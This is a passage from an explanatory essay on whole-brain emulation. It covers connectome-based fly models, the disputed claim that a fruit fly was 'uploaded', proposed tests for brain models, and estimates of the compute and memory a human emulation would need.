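Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the model and looked at which other neurons fired. They compared the results with those from living flies, in which they used optogenetics to switch chosen neurons on or off. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight of them could activate MN9. Five of the ten are also necessary for the response in real flies, and the model identified three of those.

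These results depended on the wiring. With the real connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers shuffled the weights at random, sugar activated it in one run out of 100.

In the largest test, researchers activated 106 cell types one at a time, both in the model and in flies. The model predicted that 11 would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of those did. More surprisingly, the model predicted that Ir94e taste neurons, which earlier studies had linked to an attraction to low salt, would suppress feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. The same was true in flies.

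The grooming circuit was a more independent test, because the researchers had set W using the feeding circuit. Two groups of touch neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. One group makes 103 synapses onto it and the other makes 78. The model predicted that only the 103-synapse group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed it. The synapse counts alone would not have shown this, because at 100 spikes a second, 78 synapses supply an average drive of 10.7 millivolts, well over the 7 needed. In the model, three inhibitory neurons appear to cancel that drive, since silencing them lets the 78-synapse group activate aBN1 too. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

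Of the 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiment. This somewhat overstates how well the model predicts, because only 14 of the 106 cell types in the large test lift the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" for all of them would have been right 87% of the time. Without that test, accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one tuned number. Raising or lowering W by 30% reduced overall accuracy only to 88% or 85%.

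The tests also covered very little of the brain. Even the strongest sugar signal made only 455 of the 127,400 neurons fire. The rest stayed silent, because neurons in the model never fire without input. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model fails wherever a circuit works by releasing cells from constant inhibition. This may be why it was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, which appears to promote feeding by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron.

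Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in flies but not in the model. Disrupting Usnea's ability to process neuropeptides had the same effect on the flies' behavior as silencing the cell, which suggests that it relies on signals the connectome doesn't show. Some of the model's successes also depend on a guess about glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

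Eon Systems, a company where Shiu now works, has since connected the model to a virtual body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes as largely missing from the model. For example, the model has no hunger, whereas a real fly responds differently to sugar when hungry than when full.

It is unclear how far this approach would work for mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of their function, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. If so, errors in synaptic strength would probably do more damage in a model of a human brain than in a model of a fly brain.

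### Training the network on a task

If researchers know what a circuit is for, they can search for parameter values that make it do that job. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, laid out according to the connectome. The model's neurons don't spike, because many neurons in the fly's early visual system don't.

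The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, and all connections between the same two types have the same strength per synapse. That left 734 unknown numbers. Without a connectome, there would have been more than a million. They set these 734 numbers by using gradient descent, a standard machine-learning method, to train the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity.

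They repeated the training 50 times from different starting values, then compared the ten best networks with the results of 26 earlier experimental studies. Some neurons in the fly's eye respond mainly to light turning on and others to light turning off. The median prediction across the networks was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The networks also reproduced the direction-sensitive responses of two well-studied families of neurons, T4 and T5.

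Both the wiring and training on the task were necessary for accurate predictions. With the correct wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns, the networks predicted on and off preferences well but direction preferences poorly. When the researchers trained networks on the task with only a coarse diagram of which cell types connect, the networks predicted neural activity poorly.

Good performance on the task did not guarantee the right mechanism. One type of T4 neuron prefers upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 networks it preferred upward motion, in others it preferred downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The average task errors for the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group did only slightly better than the others. Recordings from even a few neurons can help rule out wrong solutions. For example, selecting the networks with the correct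 T4 preference also picked out those with the correct behaviour in two of the cell types that feed into that neuron.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when the method should work, using small artificial networks whose activity they knew. With only a map of which neurons were connected, and not how strongly, their predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed and at 0.38 when 80% did. When they added a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Sparse wiring, which real brains have, helps because it leaves fewer connection strengths to find.

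The bigger obstacle to using this method on a whole brain is choosing the task. Motion detection has an obvious measure of success, but nobody can write down the task that the human prefrontal cortex performs. Even the fly's visual system computes many things besides motion.

### Fitting a model to recorded activity

A digital twin is a model trained on recordings to predict the activity of a brain or brain region. It needs no wiring diagram. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. It trained a neural network on data from eight of the mice, with the video and the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed as inputs.

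Most of the network is a shared core that represents what is common to vision across mice. To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and trained only the smaller parts that adapt it to that animal and its neurons. They scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and the recordings, as a fraction of the highest correlation that the noise in the data would allow. Models with the shared core reached a median score of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The shared core also improved predictions of how neurons respond to moving dots, noise patterns and other images unlike anything in the training videos.

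Wang and colleagues built such a twin for the mouse whose cubic millimetre of cortex was later scanned in the MICrONS project. Researchers can therefore run experiments on a model of neurons that no longer exist and compare the results with those neurons' wiring. The numbers that the twin uses to describe each neuron's responses also contain some anatomical information. From these numbers alone, a simple classifier could identify which of 11 types a neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance.

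A digital twin of this kind is a simulation rather than an emulation because its artificial network does not follow the brain's circuits. It also covers only excitatory neurons in one part of the brain, in mice held still in front of a screen. The microscope captured six or seven frames a second, too slow to time individual spikes. For emulation, twins may be most useful as a source of data on how neurons in a scanned brain used to respond. Andreas Tolias, who led the mouse work, is now training larger models of about a billion parameters, according to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*.

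Researchers can't record thousands of single neurons across a healthy person's brain, so digital twins of human brains rely on coarser signals. Meta trained its TRIBE v2 model on brain scans from more than 700 volunteers and reports that it can predict responses in people it was not trained on. On 2 November 2026, Stanford announced a project that will collect much more data from each person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding it, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

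The project will combine two kinds of scanner. A powerful magnetic resonance scanner measures blood flow to within about a millimetre, but blood flow changes slowly. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields of active neurons to within a millisecond but locates the neurons poorly. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that on 11 November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

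The team hopes that a model which matches both signals, along with people's behaviour, will show brain activity in more detail than either scanner can. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the model could rival recordings from inside the brain. This is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to confirm for single neurons because a huge number of firing patterns among the thousands of neurons in one cubic millimetre would produce the same signal. The model could be very useful in medicine without bringing emulation much closer.

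### Modelling the biophysics in detail

The most literal approach is to model the currents in each cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out equations for the squid's giant axon that modellers still use today:

C dv/dt = I − Σ g_k (v − E_k)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the incoming current. Each type of ion channel, k, has a conductance g_k, which rises and falls with the voltage, and a voltage E_k at which its current reverses. A detailed model divides a neuron into many compartments and solves this equation in each. Unlike an integrate-and-fire model, it can represent computation within a single dendrite, but the modeler has to find the density of each type of channel in every part of every type of cell.

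The worm *C. elegans* is the most manageable case. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm in 2024, with multi-compartment models of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's cell types, so the team fitted models to those cells and used them as templates for the rest. They then adjusted the connection strengths until the neurons' activity was correlated in the same way as in living worms. When joined to a virtual body, the model wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. The connections stay fixed after the adjustment, so the model cannot learn. Its data come from many animals, so it is not a copy of any particular worm.

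Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, tried the same level of detail in mammals, aiming to simulate a whole mouse brain and eventually a human one. In 2015 the project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and around 37 million synapses. No connectome of that tissue existed, so the team recorded and traced a sample of real cells, then used software to fill the volume with similar cells and place synapses where axons passed close to dendrites. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that the team had not tuned it to match. But the project closed at the end of 2024 without simulating a whole mouse brain in this much detail.

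In 2009 Markram said a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union made a version of that goal one of its flagship science projects, the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow approach and its management. The project then changed its leadership and concentrated on shared tools. It produced detailed brain atlases, simulation software, two large neuromorphic computers and personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery, but it did not produce a simulated human brain.

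This doesn't show that detailed models can't work. Blue Brain had realistic cells but statistical wiring, while Shiu and colleagues used real wiring but treated all cells as identical. Nobody has yet combined measured wiring with measured cell properties across a whole brain. More detailed equations don't help much if most of the numbers in them are guesses, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe models as "severely data-constrained".

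### Why plasticity is the hardest part

The fly and worm models all run with fixed synapses. A human emulation with fixed synapses might think and talk normally for a short time, but it could not form lasting memories. Language models also usually run with fixed weights, but they can use the full text of a long document or conversation. The emulation could hold new information only in its ongoing activity and short-lived synaptic changes, so it would do poorly at any job that takes more than a few minutes.

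Brains change at several speeds, and researchers know less about the slower changes:

| Timescale | What changes | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Well-tested equations |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use | Simple equations that fit laboratory recordings |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | Rules fitted to a few laboratory procedures |
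| Hours to days | New proteins stabilise some of these changes, partly during sleep | Few usable models |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Poorly understood |

A common rule for changes in synapse strength that take minutes to hours depends on the timing of spikes. If an input arrives a time Δt before the neuron fires, the synapse strengthens by A × e^(−Δt/τ). If it arrives Δt after the neuron fires, the synapse weakens by B × e^(−Δt/τ). τ is around 20 milliseconds, and researchers estimate A and B by triggering pairs of spikes in the laboratory, often in slices of brain tissue. Nobody knows how well such rules describe a brain during normal activity. The basic rule also has no term for dopamine, stress hormones, sleep or genes, all of which affect learning. Modellers can add a term for dopamine, but they then need to know how much dopamine reaches each synapse.

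Scanning cannot reveal the missing rules for how synapses change, because it destroys the tissue and so records each synapse only once. Working out a rule requires observing the synapse at two or more moments. Researchers could scan one animal before training and another after it, but the two brains would have differed even without the training. Microscopes can follow some synapses near the surface of a living mouse's cortex for weeks and show them growing or shrinking, but not the molecular changes inside them or all the signals that caused those changes.

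Errors in these learning rules may also matter more than errors elsewhere. People can lose a fair amount of brain tissue and still hold a conversation, whereas sedatives such as benzodiazepines can stop someone from forming memories while they are awake and talking. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might pass every short test and then drift from normal human behaviour over days or weeks.

The most direct solution is to measure the rules cell by cell. A laboratory would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate each one in a chosen way, preserve it after a set time, and read out its molecular state. Each measurement destroys the neuron, so it gives only one point in time. The 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition gives a rough estimate, made with the help of the AI model Claude, of $30 to $100 per measurement before equipment. One million measurements would cost about $100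 million in total, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, regardless of funding.

Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers want to test each with ten patterns of input, in ten chemical environments, at ten points in time. That makes a million combinations, and repeating each one 100 times to average out noise would require 100 million measurements. Most people's brains probably share the same rules, so researchers might have to make these measurements only once. But neurons in a dish lack a body, sleep and most of the connections they would have in a brain, so the rules measured there may not hold in a living brain.

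## Testing whether a model reproduces the brain

A virtual animal can behave convincingly even if its simulated brain contributes very little. The software that moves the body may already contain a complete walking program, or a network trained to turn brain activity into movement may be flexible enough to produce the right movement from almost any activity. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation excludes such models because it requires the right update rule as well as the right outputs. The videos of virtual flies that millions of people watched in 2026 show only the outputs.

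### The Eon fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana. The fly stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, then walks on and eats. Beside it, dots in the shape of a fly's brain light up. Many viewers assumed that the company had uploaded a fly, and on 8 March its chief executive confirmed this in a post titled *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

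Eon built the fly by joining published models. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' integrate-and-fire model, and Lappalainen and colleagues' network supplies the activity of the visual system. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that its developers based on an X-ray scan of a real one. Eon Systems describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world switch on matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
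2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. Software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into commands for the body.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Eon says that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The bigger simplification is in step 3, where Eon reads only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and another group starts grooming. Feeding depends on MN9, the motor neuron that Shiu and colleagues used to tune their model. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron's firing affects the body, and admit the choices are somewhat arbitrary.

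Separate controllers, not the brain model, move the legs. Their developers trained them to imitate walking flies, so a signal that means little more than "go forward" produces a coordinated six-legged walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the Eon fly has none of them. The visual activity is prominent in the video but affects the fly's behavior so little that Eon calls it "decorative".

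The same essay argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of the body performing a similar task without a connectome. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's built-in stabilisers can turn even noisy, badly timed signals into a clean step. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment, in which case nobody can tell whether the brain model is choosing between actions.

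The connectome probably does help to trigger feeding in the Eon fly, because in Shiu and colleagues' original tests, sugar activated MN9 through the real wiring and almost never through shuffled wiring. But the video can't show this, and the brain model doesn't produce the fly's most lifelike feature, its walk.

### What the 91% measured

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly "has 91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches the share of the brain model's predictions that Shiu and colleagues found correct in 2024, before the model had a body. Those predictions concerned only the feeding and grooming circuits, not how a virtual fly walks, finds food or switches between activities, so the 91% does not measure how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

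Eon also claimed in its launch material, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the brain model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". This number probably comes from the test of 106 cell types, in which the model was right about 101. Most of those cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so a high score is easy to reach.

### The founders' claim and the company's caveats

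Wissner-Gross called the fly "a copy of a biological brain, wired neuron-to-neuron from electron microscopy data", in a statement that accompanies Tangermann (2026), *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix*. In a post, Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" but conceded that it cannot form long-term memories, and that Eon could not trace the fly's motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body of the fly that FlyWire mapped.

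Two days later Eon published a technical account with a much longer list of limits. Besides its simplified neurons, the model has only a few senses and behaviours, and its links between brain and body are approximations. Eon also warned readers not to treat the fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu, the company's head of engineering, conceded in an interview for The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested "embodied model" as a better name.

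Andregg has defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that Shiu and colleagues' model would then have been a partial upload in 2024, before Eon worked on it, and so would any other model that uses anatomical wiring. This objection is hard to answer because Eon's own contribution was to connect the brain model to a body, which is useful engineering but doesn't make the brain model more accurate. The connection was also the one part that outsiders could not check at launch, since Eon had released code only for the brain model, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

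### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton's lab at the University of Washington set out to show how little a realistic walk can prove. The lab started the project in December 2025 and posted a first version within weeks of Eon's announcement. In the version of *The digital sphinx* that the journal eLife published with reviews in August, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, to a virtual fly.

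The worm's 302 neurons exchange graded signals instead of spikes, and the strength of each connection depends on the number of synapses. The researchers kept these connections fixed. They randomly mixed 148 signals about the angles and movements of the fly's legs and body and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether those neurons normally detect touch or chemicals. They added an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. They trained this network with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, and rewarded it for matching the recorded joint movements of real flies.

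The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless". A fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total, and a biologist can learn nothing about worms or flies from the activity of the worm's cells in the model. They conclude that a model can match an animal's behaviour without matching its biology, and that an unrealistic connection between brain and body spoils the whole model even if both parts are accurate.

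*The digital sphinx* also makes a stronger claim, that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's connectome. All the learning happens in the network that drives the fly's legs, so the paper argues that the connectome only supplies activity rich enough for that network to use. The paper does not test this claim. In the reviews that eLife published with it, one reviewer asked for the connectome to be replaced with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system with changing activity, to see whether the fly still walked.

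Two other reviewers suggested that the worm's circuit might be contributing to the result. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and neuroscientists think that simple rhythm-generating circuits also drive walking in flies. The trained network may therefore have converted a rhythm already present in the worm's circuit into steps. One of these reviewers suspected that the method would work less well for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

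Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm to the fly's legs. In their account, the fly's steps send cyclic signals into the worm's sensory neurons, and the rest of the worm's network follows. Cutting off those signals to see whether the rhythm continues would help test this explanation, as would using the shuffled connectome. Without these controls, the experiment doesn't show that wiring is irrelevant. Its main conclusion doesn't depend on them, because a model with entirely the wrong brain produced a convincing walk whether or not the worm supplied a rhythm.

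The sphinx is not a replica of the Eon fly, because Eon had published too little for anyone to copy its system. Eon's technical account describes hand-chosen links to ready-made walking controllers, whereas Brunton's lab trained the link. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. That is an informed guess, which Eon could easily test.

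One reviewer noted that Brunton's team knew their model was meaningless because they had designed it that way. The reviewer asked how the team would have found out whether the result meant anything if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly.

### Flies that play video games

The question became more pressing in September 2026. On 3 September, Janelia announced its finished map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. The next day, a graduate student named Evan Sinclair Smith posted a video of all 166,700 neurons running inside the game Minecraft. He had built it with help from GPT-6 Astra. Ferreira (2026) reports in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* that within days other people were using the connectome to play Doom and Beat Saber, park a car and trade bitcoin.

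A typical set-up converts the game screen into stimulation of sensory neurons and the activity of other neurons into button presses. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* describes a Doom project in which damage to the player also stimulates two dopamine neurons, intended as punishment. In a similar project, Super Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

Mineault looked for the source code behind these videos and concluded that most of those he could check were not "real", meaning they did not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber player said it was overtrained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own connections until it performed the task. Mineault writes that in such cases "the connectome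 is beside the point". This is the same problem as with the sphinx, and changing the connections makes it worse because the wiring being tested is then no longer the fly's.

Mineault still welcomes the videos as a way to interest people in neuroscience. The male map could also improve serious models, because it includes the nerve cord that the Eon fly lacks. Researchers could then drive the legs with the fly's own circuits instead of ready-made walking controllers. But Mineault calls getting a complete loop to work in an intact connectome "a research-grade problem".

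### Five tests for a brain model

There is no agreed standard for judging an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the field's main problems and ask for tests of neural activity, of behaviour in a body, and of responses to controlled interference with the brain. The Carboncopies Foundation wants a model to match the brain's internal states both when the animal is performing a task and when it isn't. These proposals, together with the control that the sphinx lacked, suggest five tests.

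| Test | What a pass rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predict neural activity that the modellers held back | The body is doing all the work | The model may get the right activity from the wrong mechanism |
| Predict the effect of silencing or stimulating cells | The model contains only correlations | Circuits that nobody has interfered with |
| Beat the same model with shuffled wiring | The connectome makes no difference | The properties of cells and synapses |
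| Produce behaviour that played no part in the fitting | The model has memorised its outputs | A general-purpose controller may be producing the behaviour |
| Learn and forget as the animal does | The synapses are fixed, or change by a badly wrong rule | Learning of kinds that nobody has tested |

No existing model passes all five tests for a whole brain. Shiu and colleagues' model does well on the second, third and fourth, but only in the feeding and grooming circuits.

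One test of a model is whether it predicts neural activity that was not used to build it. Models of parts of the visual system, including Lappalainen and colleagues' fly network and the digital twins of mouse cortex, already do well on this test. But the twins contain no wiring diagram, so predicting activity well is not enough to show that a model is an emulation.

Carboncopies suggests testing whether a model reproduces the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing. As the fly turns, a patch of activity moves around the ring, so a modeller could rotate a virtual fly and check whether the patch moves by the right amount. Simple model neurons may be enough for this, since Shiu and colleagues mention an earlier integrate-and-fire model that reproduced the compass. Eon's technical account reports no such test. Eon's model would have more trouble matching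 the brain of a resting fly, because the model's neurons never fire without input, while many real neurons do.

**Silencing and stimulating cells** is the most useful test of mechanism, because a model that has learned only which neurons tend to fire together will often fail to predict what happens when researchers switch one of them off. Shiu and colleagues used their model to predict which neurons a fly needs in order to extend its proboscis towards water, then silenced 11 types of neuron in living flies. The model was right about five of the six types it had marked as necessary and four of the five it had marked as unnecessary.

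This is much harder across a whole nervous system, such as the worm's. When researchers stimulate the worm's neurons and film the rest, the connectome alone predicts the spread of activity poorly, apparently because many signals travel outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others, which they call an effectome. Small transparent animals are the natural place to start because light can reach most of their neurons.

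**Shuffling the wiring** is a control that costs almost nothing, since it needs only a computer. Shiu and colleagues kept the overall distribution of connection strengths and scrambled everything else, which can show that the wiring matters but not which features of it matter. A stricter shuffle would keep each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, or swap connections only between neurons of the same type. If the model includes a trained part, as the sphinx and several of the game players do, the modeller must retrain that part on the shuffled network, with the same data and for just as long. Otherwise the shuffled version may fail only because that part was never trained on its activity.

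The Beat Saber player fails a test of **new behaviour** as soon as the song changes. Shiu and colleagues tuned their model on feeding, and it passed a version of this test by predicting responses in the grooming circuit. An approaching object already activates escape neurons in the Eon fly's brain model, but when Eon published its account, it had not yet connected those neurons to the body. Eon could run a similar test by connecting them, changing nothing else, and comparing the timing of the fly's escapes with that of real flies.

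As Carboncopies stresses, the score should measure how similar the model is to the animal, not how well it performs the task. Finding food faster than any real fly would make a virtual fly a worse emulation.

**Learning over time.** The Eon fly fails this test because its synapses are fixed. The models that play games have not done much better. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) discusses a developer who tried several ways to get the connectome to improve at Pong, without success. A living fly might not be able to learn Pong either, so the failure is weak evidence against the model. Stimulating dopamine neurons, as in the Doom project, can teach a model only if it contains a rule for how dopamine changes synapses. On 14 September two other developers announced they had found neurons in the connectome that could support navigation through rapid changes in synaptic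 strength. Their post, which Ferreira reproduces, does not compare the result with learning in living flies.

A fairer test would use a task that flies are known to learn, such as avoiding an odour that comes with an electric shock. Researchers would put real flies and the model through the same training, then compare how quickly they learn and how much they remember a day later. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by whether their learning lasts for seconds, days or years. A human emulation that had to hold down a job would need learning that lasts for years.

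Carboncopies also asks whether an upload carries the memories of the individual animal. Researchers could test this in flies by training one group to avoid an odour and another to approach it, scanning a brain from each group, and building a model of each brain using identical rules. If each model showed its fly's trained preference before any further training, the scans must have captured the memories. To rule out chance, they would need to repeat this with many brains, but each fly connectome still takes decades of human work to proofread.

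## The hardware an emulation needs and what denser computing would change

How powerful a computer a model that passed all those tests would need depends on how much detail the model includes, so Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two cases for the human brain. In the simpler case, every neuron is an integrate-and-fire unit. In the more detailed case, each neuron has five compartments that follow Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, and each synapse briefly weakens or strengthens with use. Both cases leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells).

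### Operations per second

The detailed model updates every neuron and synapse once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, or 10,000 times a second:

| | Number | Operations per update | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 345 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98% of which are for simulating synapses. Modeling each neuron with 500 compartments instead of five would therefore only triple the total, if the operations needed for the compartments grew in proportion to their number.

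The Shenzhen supercomputer LineShine became the world's top-ranked in June 2026 by sustaining 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). The emulation would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹, which six or seven LineShines could supply. Zanichelli and colleagues note that xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰. But it can reach that peak only with tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units perform about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the emulation would need about 210,000 H100s.

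Most of this work is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all of a synapse's 10,000 updates record that nothing has happened. Between spikes the synapse's state decays along a known curve. An event-driven program waits for the next spike and then calculates all the decay since the last one, which takes about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second on average, the synapses need:

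1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

That is 800 times less than before. The total falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷, because the voltage in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron changes continuously and the program still has to update it at every step. The neurons now account for 95% of the work.

Real software would gain less than this. Graphics chips handle scattered events inefficiently, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that keeping track of events can cancel much of the saving in dense networks that fire often. Long-term plasticity would also add some computation. A reasonable range for the whole emulation is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, which 4,500 to 15,000 H100s could supply.

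### Why memory becomes the limit

The computer has to store every synapse's state, even when the synapse is silent and needs no arithmetic. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Long-term plasticity needs extra variables for each synapse, which would roughly double that, but storing some of the numbers less precisely would reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need about 44,000 chips to hold its synapses, at least three times as many as it needs for arithmetic.

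The 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, with 20,000 as the central figure. The lower figures assume that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the emulation behaves, an assumption nobody has tested on a biologically detailed model.

The essay also concludes that memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write their memory, would no longer be a constraint. This seems optimistic. If each synaptic event moves 64 bytes, an emulation needs 11 petabytes per second when neurons fire once a second. Twenty thousand H100s have a combined peak of 60 petabytes per second, but scattered reads typically achieve only 10–30% of the peak, or 6 to 18 petabytes per second. That may be just enough if neurons fire once a second, but not if they fire three times a second.

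Hardware trends have made this problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Engineers call the widening gap the memory wall. Memory capacity has lagged as well. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

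### Price and speed

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The central estimate of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million for a year of continuous running. That hourly cost is 200 times that of a senior professional, who costs an employer about $200 an hour. The same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large language model, if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips.

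A faster emulation would do more work per hour, but emulations are hard to speed up. To run in real time, the computer must complete each 0.1-millisecond step within 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons, and solving their equations takes about 11 microseconds. Even if communication took no time, the emulation could run at most nine times faster than a person. The 2026 essay puts the practical limit at about five times. Adding chips shortens the calculation but not the time a signal takes to cross the network. On LineShine, a single hop takes about one microsecond, which is all the time available for a step at 100 times human speed.

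This limit is less strict than it appears. Signals in a brain also take time to travel, so a chip can often send a spike well before it is due at the receiving neuron. The limit is also based on general-purpose chips, and some specialised circuits already run small networks much faster than biological ones.

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to match what the brain can do by any method, not just emulation. He thought that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. The detailed emulation needs 14,000 times as much without the event-driven shortcut, while a single H100 comes close to Carlsmith's figure when it can use its tensor cores. An emulation has to reproduce a great deal of biology that may contribute nothing to the result, because its builders don't know which parts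 they can leave out. If Carlsmith is right, AI with human abilities doesn't need denser hardware, though cheaper hardware could still make the right software easier to find.

### The largest simulations so far

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes running a model called Digital Brain, with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired seven times a second on average, and up to 119 seconds at other firing rates. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a model of the same size, attributes the slow speed to memory and communication rather than arithmetic.

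The largest simulation yet dates from September 2026. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. The program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1% of what those nodes can theoretically do. Messages between processors averaged 357 bytes, but network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled spikes heading the same way and used the brain's signal delays to send many of them early. The program ran up to 3.6 times as fast with this method as with standard communication software.

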